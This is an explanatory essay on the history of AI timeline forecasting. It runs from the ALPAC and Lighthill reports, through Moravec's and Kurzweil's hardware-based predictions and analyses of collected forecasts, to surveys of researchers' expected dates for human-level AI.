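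The report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years. Hutchins adds that the break was less sudden than people remember. Georgetown had received nothing since 1963 and three other universities had already stopped, while projects at Wayne State and Texas continued into the 1970s. Pierce still wanted research on computers and language to continue. In a statement printed at the front of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), he recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. That was more than the agencies had been spending on translation and related work, which the committee put at an average of about $2 million a year.

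In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the whole field. He spent two months on the review, which the council published with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill found some respectable work in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the research meant to connect the two, which involved building robots and general problem-solving programs. He blamed its failures mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possibilities that had defeated the search programs of the 1960s. He found that programs did well only when their writers had supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the likely structure of a molecule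 from the masses of its fragments. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

"Able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill disagreed, siding with those who thought it unrealistic to expect even a general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the century. He was right about that, but too pessimistic about narrower tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s the Post Office was using it to sort mail (Moravec, 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*).

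The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that general research had its own clear aim, to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that applied work would be difficult without such research. The funders were not persuaded. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade.

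Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began, and the answer depends largely on which funders one counts. Some choose 1973, the year of Lighthill's report and roughly when DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes 1966 to 1973 as "a dose of reality". That period begins with the translation report and includes a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert that proved limits on simple neural networks. Funding for such networks then collapsed. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up.

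### The expert-system boom

The boom was based on the same lesson that Lighthill had drawn from DENDRAL. An expert system is built for one subject rather than for general intelligence. Its builders interview specialists and write down what they know as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, finds a rule whose conditions match the facts of the case, adds its conclusion to those facts, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. In a system for assembling computer orders, for example, one rule might add a controller to any order that has a disk drive but nothing to run it. The controller takes up space, which might then trigger a rule about cabinets. Such a system can perform its task very well, but it fails on cases its builders did not foresee, and it usually cannot learn by itself, so somebody has to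 write more rules.

The Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, the first commercially successful expert system. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, report that it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. They also report that DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, saving an estimated $10 million a year in total. That is about $100,000 per system, far less than R1 saved. Still, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

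In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States answered with a research consortium that also worked on chip design, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Japan had not built intelligent computers ten years later, and the Wikipedia article *AI winter* lists the "quiet disappearance" of the project's original goals among the disappointments of the 1990s.

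Muehlhauser thinks the excitement over expert systems was mostly about narrow products, though people often describe this episode as the second time that AI researchers promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them. The evidence largely supports him. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992 found only three, and none had much to do with expert systems. Even the press was often careful. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, but went on to describe how hard it was to get simple programs to work. In 1984 the magazine reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the new systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

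The Fifth Generation project fits this reading less well, because its promise of "intelligent computers" was broad. Some customers also thought they were buying something more general than researchers were offering. Schank described a real estate developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought an expert system was a program that holds everything somebody knows and is "just like a person". When Schank said that nobody knew how to build that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

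Schank told the story at a 1984 panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years in which the Fifth Generation project and a large US military programme both fail, every startup goes under, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". McDermott wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public, but he did not expect the worst case, "nor even a milder version of it". Ron Ohlander of DARPA thought government funding would probably continue.

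A milder version of what McDermott warned about did happen, so his warning proved more accurate than his forecast. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and the military programme cancelled new spending on AI a year later. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that by 1993 the boom was over and researchers were still worrying about a winter.

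Schank also admitted to a failed forecast of his own. Ten years earlier, when his colleague Eugene Charniak told him he was promising too much, Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. He now wondered whether fifty would be enough. Remarks like this are seldom published, so the small number of published forecasts probably understates how optimistic researchers were in private, but it is still good evidence that few of them were willing to promise human-level AI in public.

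### Moravec's arithmetic

Two of the three published forecasts came from Hans Moravec, and the third, by David Waltz, used the same kind of argument. Moravec spent the 1970s at Stanford trying to make a robot navigate using a television camera. The program needed several minutes to process each picture. McCarthy, who ran the laboratory, still held the Dartmouth view that what computers lacked was the right programs. Moravec came to think that computers were about a million times too slow. He also thought one could estimate when human-level machines would be possible by comparing the brain's computing power with the falling price of computers.

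His 1998 paper gives the fullest version of the method. It starts with the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports whether there is an edge or some movement in its small part of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

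1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second

The last step is to work out when a cheap computer will be this fast. AI researchers' machines ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, so they had to become 200,000 times as fast, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. If speed doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, computers reach the required speed around 2016. They reach it around 2024 if speed doubles every 18 months, and around 2033 if it doubles every two years. Moravec expected home computers to be this fast before 2030.

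This method tolerates large errors in the brain estimate, since a hundredfold error amounts to fewer than seven doublings and moves the date by about 7 to 13 years. The estimate is uncertain because scaling up by volume assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. When Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, he got a tenth as much. His check against chess is weak too. Deep Blue played at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and was roughly Kasparov's equal. Moravec argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which is the fraction needed to make the figures agree, but nobody had measured it.

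Moravec changed his forecast dates considerably, as he describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) and in the preface to his 1998 book (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*). The first forecast in the table comes from *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978).

| Year of forecast | Estimate for the brain, in operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
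|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 1 trillion | A million or more linked microprocessors, built in a crash programme | About 1988 |
| About 1980 | About 1 trillion | A supercomputer costing millions of dollars | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 personal computer | About 2028 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | Enough power before 2030; humanlike competence about 2038 |

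The first two forecast dates have passed, and the forecast wait grew from ten years to forty. It grew partly because Moravec stopped expecting anyone to spend billions of dollars on the machine and began forecasting when it would be cheap.

The forecasts of computing power itself have held up well. The fastest supercomputers passed a trillion operations a second in the late 1990s, and by the early 2000s several could do more than ten trillion. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, does about 80 trillion. Its speed and price are close to what Moravec forecast in 1998, and it arrived earlier than he predicted.

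The supercomputers of 2000 did not think like people, although by Moravec's earlier estimates they were powerful enough. His method estimates when the hardware will be available, but not when the programs will be written or given the training that makes them useful. Moravec had offered an answer to this in 1978, arguing that "with enough power anything will fly". Designing an efficient aeroplane from first principles is slow, but someone with a strong enough engine can get a bad one into the air and then improve it. Researchers with fast computers could similarly try many crude schemes and keep whatever worked. He also attributed the lack of progress so far to the computers available to AI programs, which had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Machines began to read text and recognise speech soon after that changed.

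This argument is better than it may have looked at the time. In 1998 Moravec expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge sets of examples, and companies to copy the finished programs onto many smaller machines. Developers of AI systems now work in much this way. McCarthy was wrong to think that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. But supercomputers had the power Moravec first said was needed long before anyone knew what to run on them, so it is better to treat the date he calculated as the earliest plausible one than as a prediction of when the technology would arrive.

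### Forecasters who kept their dates

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge also relied largely on the trend in hardware. In 1993 he wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range runs to 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated that range unchanged in *The Technological Singularity*.

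The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been the most consistent forecaster. He first gave 2029 as the date for AGI in 1999, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. His 2005 book kept that date and predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in 2045, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had "consistently said 2029". When the psychologist Gary Marcus took a later interview to mean that Kurzweil had moved the date to about 2032, Kurzweil wrote to correct him, according to Marcus (2024), *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*.

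Kurzweil's method resembles Moravec's. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he had plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, and had assumed that matching a person takes about a trillion calculations a second. That is a hundredth of Moravec's 1998 estimate, yet both men arrived at a date near 2030. Their dates must therefore also depend heavily on how cheap they assumed the machine had to be and how long they expected the software to take.

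Shane Legg (2009), later of DeepMind, wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but the mean of his probability distribution was 2028, because the distribution extended further after 2025 than before it. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, gives Legg's 90 percent interval as 2018 to 2036. Legg also expected computers capable of a billion billion operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. This was too optimistic, since the first supercomputer officially measured at that speed appeared in 2022.

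Although 2025 has passed, Legg's forecast has not failed, because its interval runs to 2036. His date has barely changed since. He still expected AGI around 2028 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he later gave even odds for 2028.

These three are exceptions to the common joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Kurzweil's predicted date was originally thirty years away and is now about three years away. If he had kept predicting thirty years, his date would now be 2056. Keeping the same date doesn't show that he is right, and it is a little suspicious that he never changed it in a quarter of a century of good and bad news.

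The definitions of AGI have changed more than the predicted dates. Kurzweil told Marcus that AGI means AI able to do any cognitive task that an educated human can, but TWiT reports that he requires it to match experts in every field at the same time. A machine could easily meet the first standard in 2029 and miss the second. Legg's even odds for 2028 are for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and he expects full AGI three to six years after that. Minimal AGI is a fair reading of the "roughly human level" he wrote about in 2009, but it is easier to reach than full AGI. In the same 2009 post, he predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AGI had arrived when it did.

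## Past predictions collected and counted

People still quote Simon, Minsky and Kurzweil because their predictions were striking, so those predictions are a poor guide to what researchers in general have expected. A fairer test is to collect every dated prediction one can find and count how they turned out. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned such a collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

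### Ninety-five dates

The forecasters stated their predictions in different forms, so Armstrong converted each one to a single year. He used the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Some predictions were about AI slightly below human level and others about AI far above it. He left their dates uncorrected because the two kinds were about equally common. He also labelled predictions from people in AI, software or related fields as expert, and those from journalists, other writers and amateurs as non-expert.

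The experts' dates for human-level AI ranged from the near future to beyond 2100, and two experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and a graph of how many years ahead they had put human-level AI looked much like the graphs for the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert predictions from non-expert ones or from past failures, and that expertise seemed to have added nothing.

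The disagreement among experts is the most damaging of these findings. If their dates are often fifty years apart, many of them will be wrong by decades no matter when AI arrives. We can conclude this without knowing who is biased or why. It doesn't imply that AI will come later than the experts say, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded only that everyone should be much less certain of any date.

The comparison with non-experts is weaker evidence. Armstrong and Sotala made it by looking at graphs, and they had only 33 predictions from non-experts. Even if those were a random sample of non-experts' views, the true share expecting AI in 16 to 25 years could easily be anywhere from about 25 to 56 percent. Journalists may also get their dates from experts, which would make the two groups look alike however good the experts were.

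Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster at 16 to 25 years weak evidence that experts prefer that range. The midpoint rule may have produced some of the cluster. Someone who says "within forty years" may mean forty years as a deadline, but a coder who reads the phrase as a range would record the midpoint, twenty years.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they counted anything. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and that give them quick feedback. Predicting the arrival of human-level AI is a task nobody has done before, and most forecasters retire before they learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a known kind of work will take, but hardly anyone can say when a new idea will come. Their example was the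 Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was then over 150 years old. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Forecasts based on computing power, like Moravec's, work only if AI needs no further insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never argued for that assumption.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2007. It holds that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would have fallen there by chance.

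A person who hopes AI will rescue them, though, needs it to arrive before they die, but not necessarily shortly before. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the research group AI Impacts' 2015 revision of the collection, contains a better test. If people predicted AI within their own lifetimes, older forecasters should have predicted shorter waits. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is almost zero.

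### Who was in the collection

AI Impacts removed survey results that the original collection had counted as single predictions, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also removed some entries that seemed to come from a biased search, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes reduced the number of predictions from 95 to 65. The median stayed at 2030. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, but this matters little because a few very distant dates largely determine the mean.

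Interpreting the predictions differently changed the result more than removing some of them did. AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which each person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. This method counts "within a hundred years" as a hundred years, while the midpoint rule could count it as fifty. The median under this method was 2037, but the method can overstate the wait, because someone who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 probably expects it much sooner.

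In the revised data, different groups of experts also had very different expectations. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians are based on only 13 and 16 predictions respectively, but the gap makes sense if people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, this self-selection probably makes experts' dates too early, apparently by decades. People who volunteer a prediction in public may also be unusual. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were later by roughly a decade.

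Muehlhauser's more basic objection was that most of the forecasters came from a few small circles. He sorted the 65 forecasts and found that three groups supplied about 70 percent of them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He puts the remainder at 29, which would make the total 75. This is probably a slip for 19, since the three groups' 46 forecasts are 71 percent of 65.

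Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created, and one of the futurists from the mailing lists had co-founded MIRI. Wang and Potter seem to have found many of the people who were easiest for them to reach. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who spent time among machine-learning researchers would have collected a fairly different set of forecasts.

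More than a third of the forecasts come from interviews held within two years of each other. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI is always about twenty years away, because forecasts made at nearly the same time can't show whether the predicted wait stays constant. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the length of the predicted wait, so later forecasters gave slightly longer waits, if there was any change at all. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a trend would be hard to detect. The founders did expect shorter waits. All six predictions from before 1980 were below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, that would happen only once in 64 times.

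### Two statistical traps

Of the 95 predictions, 15 had failed and none had succeeded. The other 80 gave dates that had not yet come, so neither the low share of failures nor the lack of successes tells us much. The median predicted date is 2030, so at least half of the predictions still can't have failed in December 2026.

The same fact undermines the comparison between the failed predictions and all 95. A prediction made in 1990 could fail by 2012 only if its horizon was shorter than 22 years, and one made in 2005 only if it was shorter than seven. The failed group therefore excludes most long forecasts, regardless of their quality. The failed predictions are also among the 95, which accounts for some of the similarity between the two groups.

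The other trap is to assume that a date which keeps receding must come from bias. Suppose that human-level AI depends on an insight that could come at any time, and that the chance of its arrival is a steady 3.5 percent a year. The chance that people are still waiting after *t* years is then

e^(−0.035*t*)

and this falls to one half when

*t* = ln 2 / 0.035 ≈ 20 years

A forecaster who knows all this will always give a date twenty years away, saying 1980 in 1960, 2000 in 1980 and 2020 in 2000. Anyone looking back will see a date that kept slipping, but each answer was correct when the forecaster gave it.

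The forecaster's reasons help to distinguish this case from bias. Someone waiting for an unpredictable insight can reasonably keep predicting the same wait. But if the forecast rests on a fixed amount of work, or on the year in which computers will reach a certain speed, the remaining wait should shrink by a year every year unless there is bad news. If it doesn't shrink and the forecaster can't identify any bad news, bias is a good explanation.

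Another way is to ask forecasters about more than one date. A steady 3.5 percent a year implies about a 3 percent chance of arrival within one year, 30 percent within ten and 75 percent within forty. A forecaster who believes in a steady rate should accept all three figures, but one who chose twenty years because it sounds both exciting and safe has no reason to.

Armstrong and Sotala describe a motive of this sort, in which a researcher gains credit for relevant work without risking failure within the same career. Older researchers have less of their careers left and could safely predict shorter waits, so the motive should make predicted waits fall with age. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait, which counts against the motive, although the correlation covers non-researchers too.

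The long wait is also evidence. If the chance of success had been 3.5 percent every year since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the chance of 70 years without success would be about 9 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be about 50 percent. The wait therefore favours a lower rate, at least for the early decades, and forecasters who saw many predicted dates pass should have lengthened their expected wait somewhat. But a steady rate was never very plausible for those decades, because the chance in 1960 was close to zero if Moravec was even roughly right about the hardware.

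The most direct test of forecasters' stated odds would be to check, across many technologies, whether about half arrived by the dates they gave a 50% chance. Forecasts of human-level AI alone can't be tested this way, because it can arrive for the first time only once.

### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Luke Muehlhauser studied old forecasts while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that old forecasts are surprisingly hard to learn from. Many are too vague to score. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate "reliable" meant. Others are precise, but the matching statistics don't exist. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and one of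 the two later sources counted only those aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also seldom stated probabilities, so if half of their predictions came true, nobody can know whether they were overconfident or appropriately unsure. Forecasters usually had little reason to think that anyone would check. Nobody had asked a comparison group the same questions at the time, so scorers can't tell how hard the questions were. Where one method did better than another, something else may explain the difference, because nobody had assigned the methods at random. Success with one kind of question may not carry over to another. Muehlhauser found no study of a large, varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead that avoided all these problems.

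Several researchers have scored old forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, scored a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had called very likely by 2000 in a well-known 1967 book. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked forecasts from 16 documents on subjects ranging from population to spaceflight. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected statements about the technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel.

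| Forecasts | Scored by | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Albright | An average rating of 2 or better from eight judges, on a scale from 1 (remarkable and true) to 5 (absurd) | About 45% |
| 32 forecasts from the same book | Mullins | The event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon, early or late | 12 hits (38%) |
| 61 forecasts from a 1964 RAND study | Mullins | The same 30% rule | 11 hits (18%) |
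| All 435 forecasts that Mullins could check | Mullins | The same 30% rule | 152 hits (35%) |
| 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | Kott and Perconti | Credit from 0 to 1, with full credit if a tested system existed anywhere by 2020 | Average of 0.76 |

Mullins gives a hit rate of 16 percent for the RAND study, but 11 hits out of 61 is 18 percent, and the count of 11 matches the report's other totals.

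The scoring probably explains most of the gap between 18 percent and 0.76. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a tested prototype existed in any technologically developed country, if a company offered the system for sale, or if some force was using it even experimentally. A system that appeared fifteen years early therefore counted as a complete success, whereas under Mullins's rule it would usually be a miss. They also left out statements too vague to assess. But they made the test harder by scoring a statement that something was possible if research went well as a plain prediction. The judges were ten senior scientists employed by the US Army, who gave their verdicts before 2020.

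Both authors held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, and they argue that the result supports using long-range forecasts to plan military research. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeat the claim for a NATO audience and put accuracy at "76% or better". They concede in the earlier paper that they did not count technologies that nobody predicted, though such misses may be the worst mistakes for a military planner.

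Mullins's rule is stricter about dates, but it allows a miss of up to 30 percent of the horizon, which is three years for a forecast ten years ahead and nine for one thirty years ahead. This probably explains why forecasts more than twenty years ahead did as well in the study (36 percent) as forecasts for ten years ahead (34 percent). For example, a forecast from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level passed 380 only around 2005, but the forecast still counts as a hit because a horizon of 28 years allows a miss of up to eight years. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, used the same rule on technology forecasts and found that 38 to 39 percent succeeded up to ten years ahead, but only 14 percent beyond that.

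Mullins also found that forecasters were about equally likely to be too early and too late. This comparison leaves out forecasts of things that still don't exist, which include the most optimistic ones, because nobody can say how many years a forecast missed by until the event has happened. Those forecasts count only in the hit rate, as failures. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the common suspicion that technologists are constantly optimistic.

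Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best in Mullins's study, with 38 hits out of 80 (48 percent), while forecasts from expert judgement had 10 out of 61 (16 percent). Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so their low score may reflect harder questions or worse wording in that study. One of its forecasts, for instance, was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, was not convinced by its model of guessing.

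The Kahn and Wiener list also allows a rare check on forecasters' confidence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that they said they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the hundred estimates. Their second list, of 25 innovations they thought less likely, supports reading this as high confidence. They gave those items even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means chances between about 17 and 83 percent, so they must have put the items on the main list above 83 percent. About 45 percent of the main list came true. Someone who gave each of the hundred a 90 percent chance would have an average Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

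The failures on the list included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The successes included satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive business use of computers. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with average scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. They quote Albright's explanation that the cost and power of computers were already following steady trends in 1967.

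This supports forecasts of computer cost and speed, the part of Moravec's method that held up. It gives less support to forecasts of AI itself. The generalists Kahn and Wiener judged AI's prospects better than Minsky, a specialist. They put true artificial intelligence on their list of less likely innovations in the same year that Minsky wrote that he was convinced of success within a generation.

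One such case proves little, but it fits an older study. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it. This is better evidence than Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, because Wise knew how most of the predictions had turned out. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves.

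### Fusion power

Practical power from nuclear fusion was another of Kahn and Wiener's less likely innovations. It resembles human-level AI more closely than most of the technologies in these studies do, because it is a single hard goal that researchers have pursued since the 1950s and have repeatedly given dates for. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades". In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research establishment, said he was 90 percent certain that a machine called ZETA had achieved fusion, but within months his researchers found they had misread the evidence.

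Later dates often came with conditions. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration set out five possible budgets for fusion research and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor. Its planners expected one in 1990 with the largest budget, in 2005 with a moderate one, and possibly never with the smallest. A 1980 law aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000, but Congress did not provide the money, and spending later fell below even the smallest of the five budgets. Nobody ran the programme the planners had described, so the missed dates of 1990 and 2000 don't show whether they misjudged the physics or the engineering.

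Fusion researchers made progress while the predicted dates for fusion power slipped. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and nobody has yet run a power station on fusion.

The delays at ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, are harder to excuse. When its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, they expected the first experiments in 2016. In 2024 its managers set the start of research for 2034, so the expected wait was still ten years. The members had committed to paying for the reactor and the engineers had a design, so progress did not depend on an insight that might come in any year. The remaining wait should have shrunk by a year every year, but after eighteen years it was no shorter because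 the planners had badly underestimated the work.

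## Surveys that asked researchers for dates

Unlike public predictions, surveys include researchers who would never volunteer a date, and everyone answers the same question. Surveyed researchers have generally expected human-level AI much later than the best-known optimists did. They badly misjudged how soon AI would do original mathematics, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

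### Dates from 1972 to 2024

Donald Michie's 1972 survey is about thirty years older than any other known survey on human-level AI. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computer would show the intelligence of an adult human. About 27 percent said within 20 years, and 42 percent said it would take more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 respondents rather than 67, but either number is larger than the total number of pre-2005 predictions in the MIRI collection. These scientists expected a longer wait than the respondents to almost every survey of the next four decades, and longer than the 20 years most of them should have chosen if Simon and Minsky had spoken for the field. The answer choices seem to have been widely spaced, so some people who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. The field may also have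 become less optimistic between 1960 and 1972, which we can't check because nobody ran a survey in 1960. Even so, the 58 percent who chose 50 years or less all turned out to be too early.

The next survey of several groups of experts came forty years later. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI or one of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. For the even chance, the AGI conference-goers were the most optimistic, with a median of 2040, while the most-cited authors had a median of 2050. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied,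 and the conference groups supplied about two-thirds of all the answers, so the overall result leans towards the views of people with a special interest in the subject.

AI Impacts has since run the longest series of surveys, with nearly identical questions each time. In 2016 and 2022, project leader Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they extended the survey to six conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than respondents had the year before.

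| Year of survey | Respondents | Level of AI | Even odds by | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 | The intelligence of an adult human | 2022 | 50 years |
| 2012 to 2013 | 170 | Does most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 | About 27 to 37 years |
| 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 years |

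The surveys asked about different levels of AI, which explains some of the differences between their dates. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that equals a typical worker in most professions. HLMI has to beat human workers at every task and cost less, so it should arrive later. Even so, the 2016 respondents' date was more than thirty years after the forecasts people were quoting at the time, Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028.

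The forecast date hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the expected wait fell by about a year every year, as it should when nothing has surprised the forecasters. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and the later paper gave it as 2060.

Researchers who were surveyed twice changed their forecasts more than the field as a whole did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers contacted for the first time gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey also included people who had answered in 2016. As a group, they had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, so they expected to wait eleven years longer than they had three years earlier. They made this revision the year before OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much a language model could improve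 by being made larger.

The thirteen-year shift from 2022 to 2023 went the other way and was much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which probably contributed to the shift. The expansion from two publication venues to six may have contributed as well. Surprisingly, the expected dates for the narrower tasks in both surveys moved earlier by only about a year on average. Many of those dates were already close and had little room to move. But researchers also seem to have become more optimistic about AI in general without revising their views on each task by nearly as much.

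The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so researchers did not return to the cautious answers of 2022.

### Two questions that should have the same answer

The same 2023 survey put full automation of labor at 2116, 69 years after HLMI.

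The gap is wrong in direction as well as in size. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation that way too. Full automation of labor should therefore become possible no later than HLMI. Both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether anyone adopts them, so slow employers, unions and regulators can't explain the delay.

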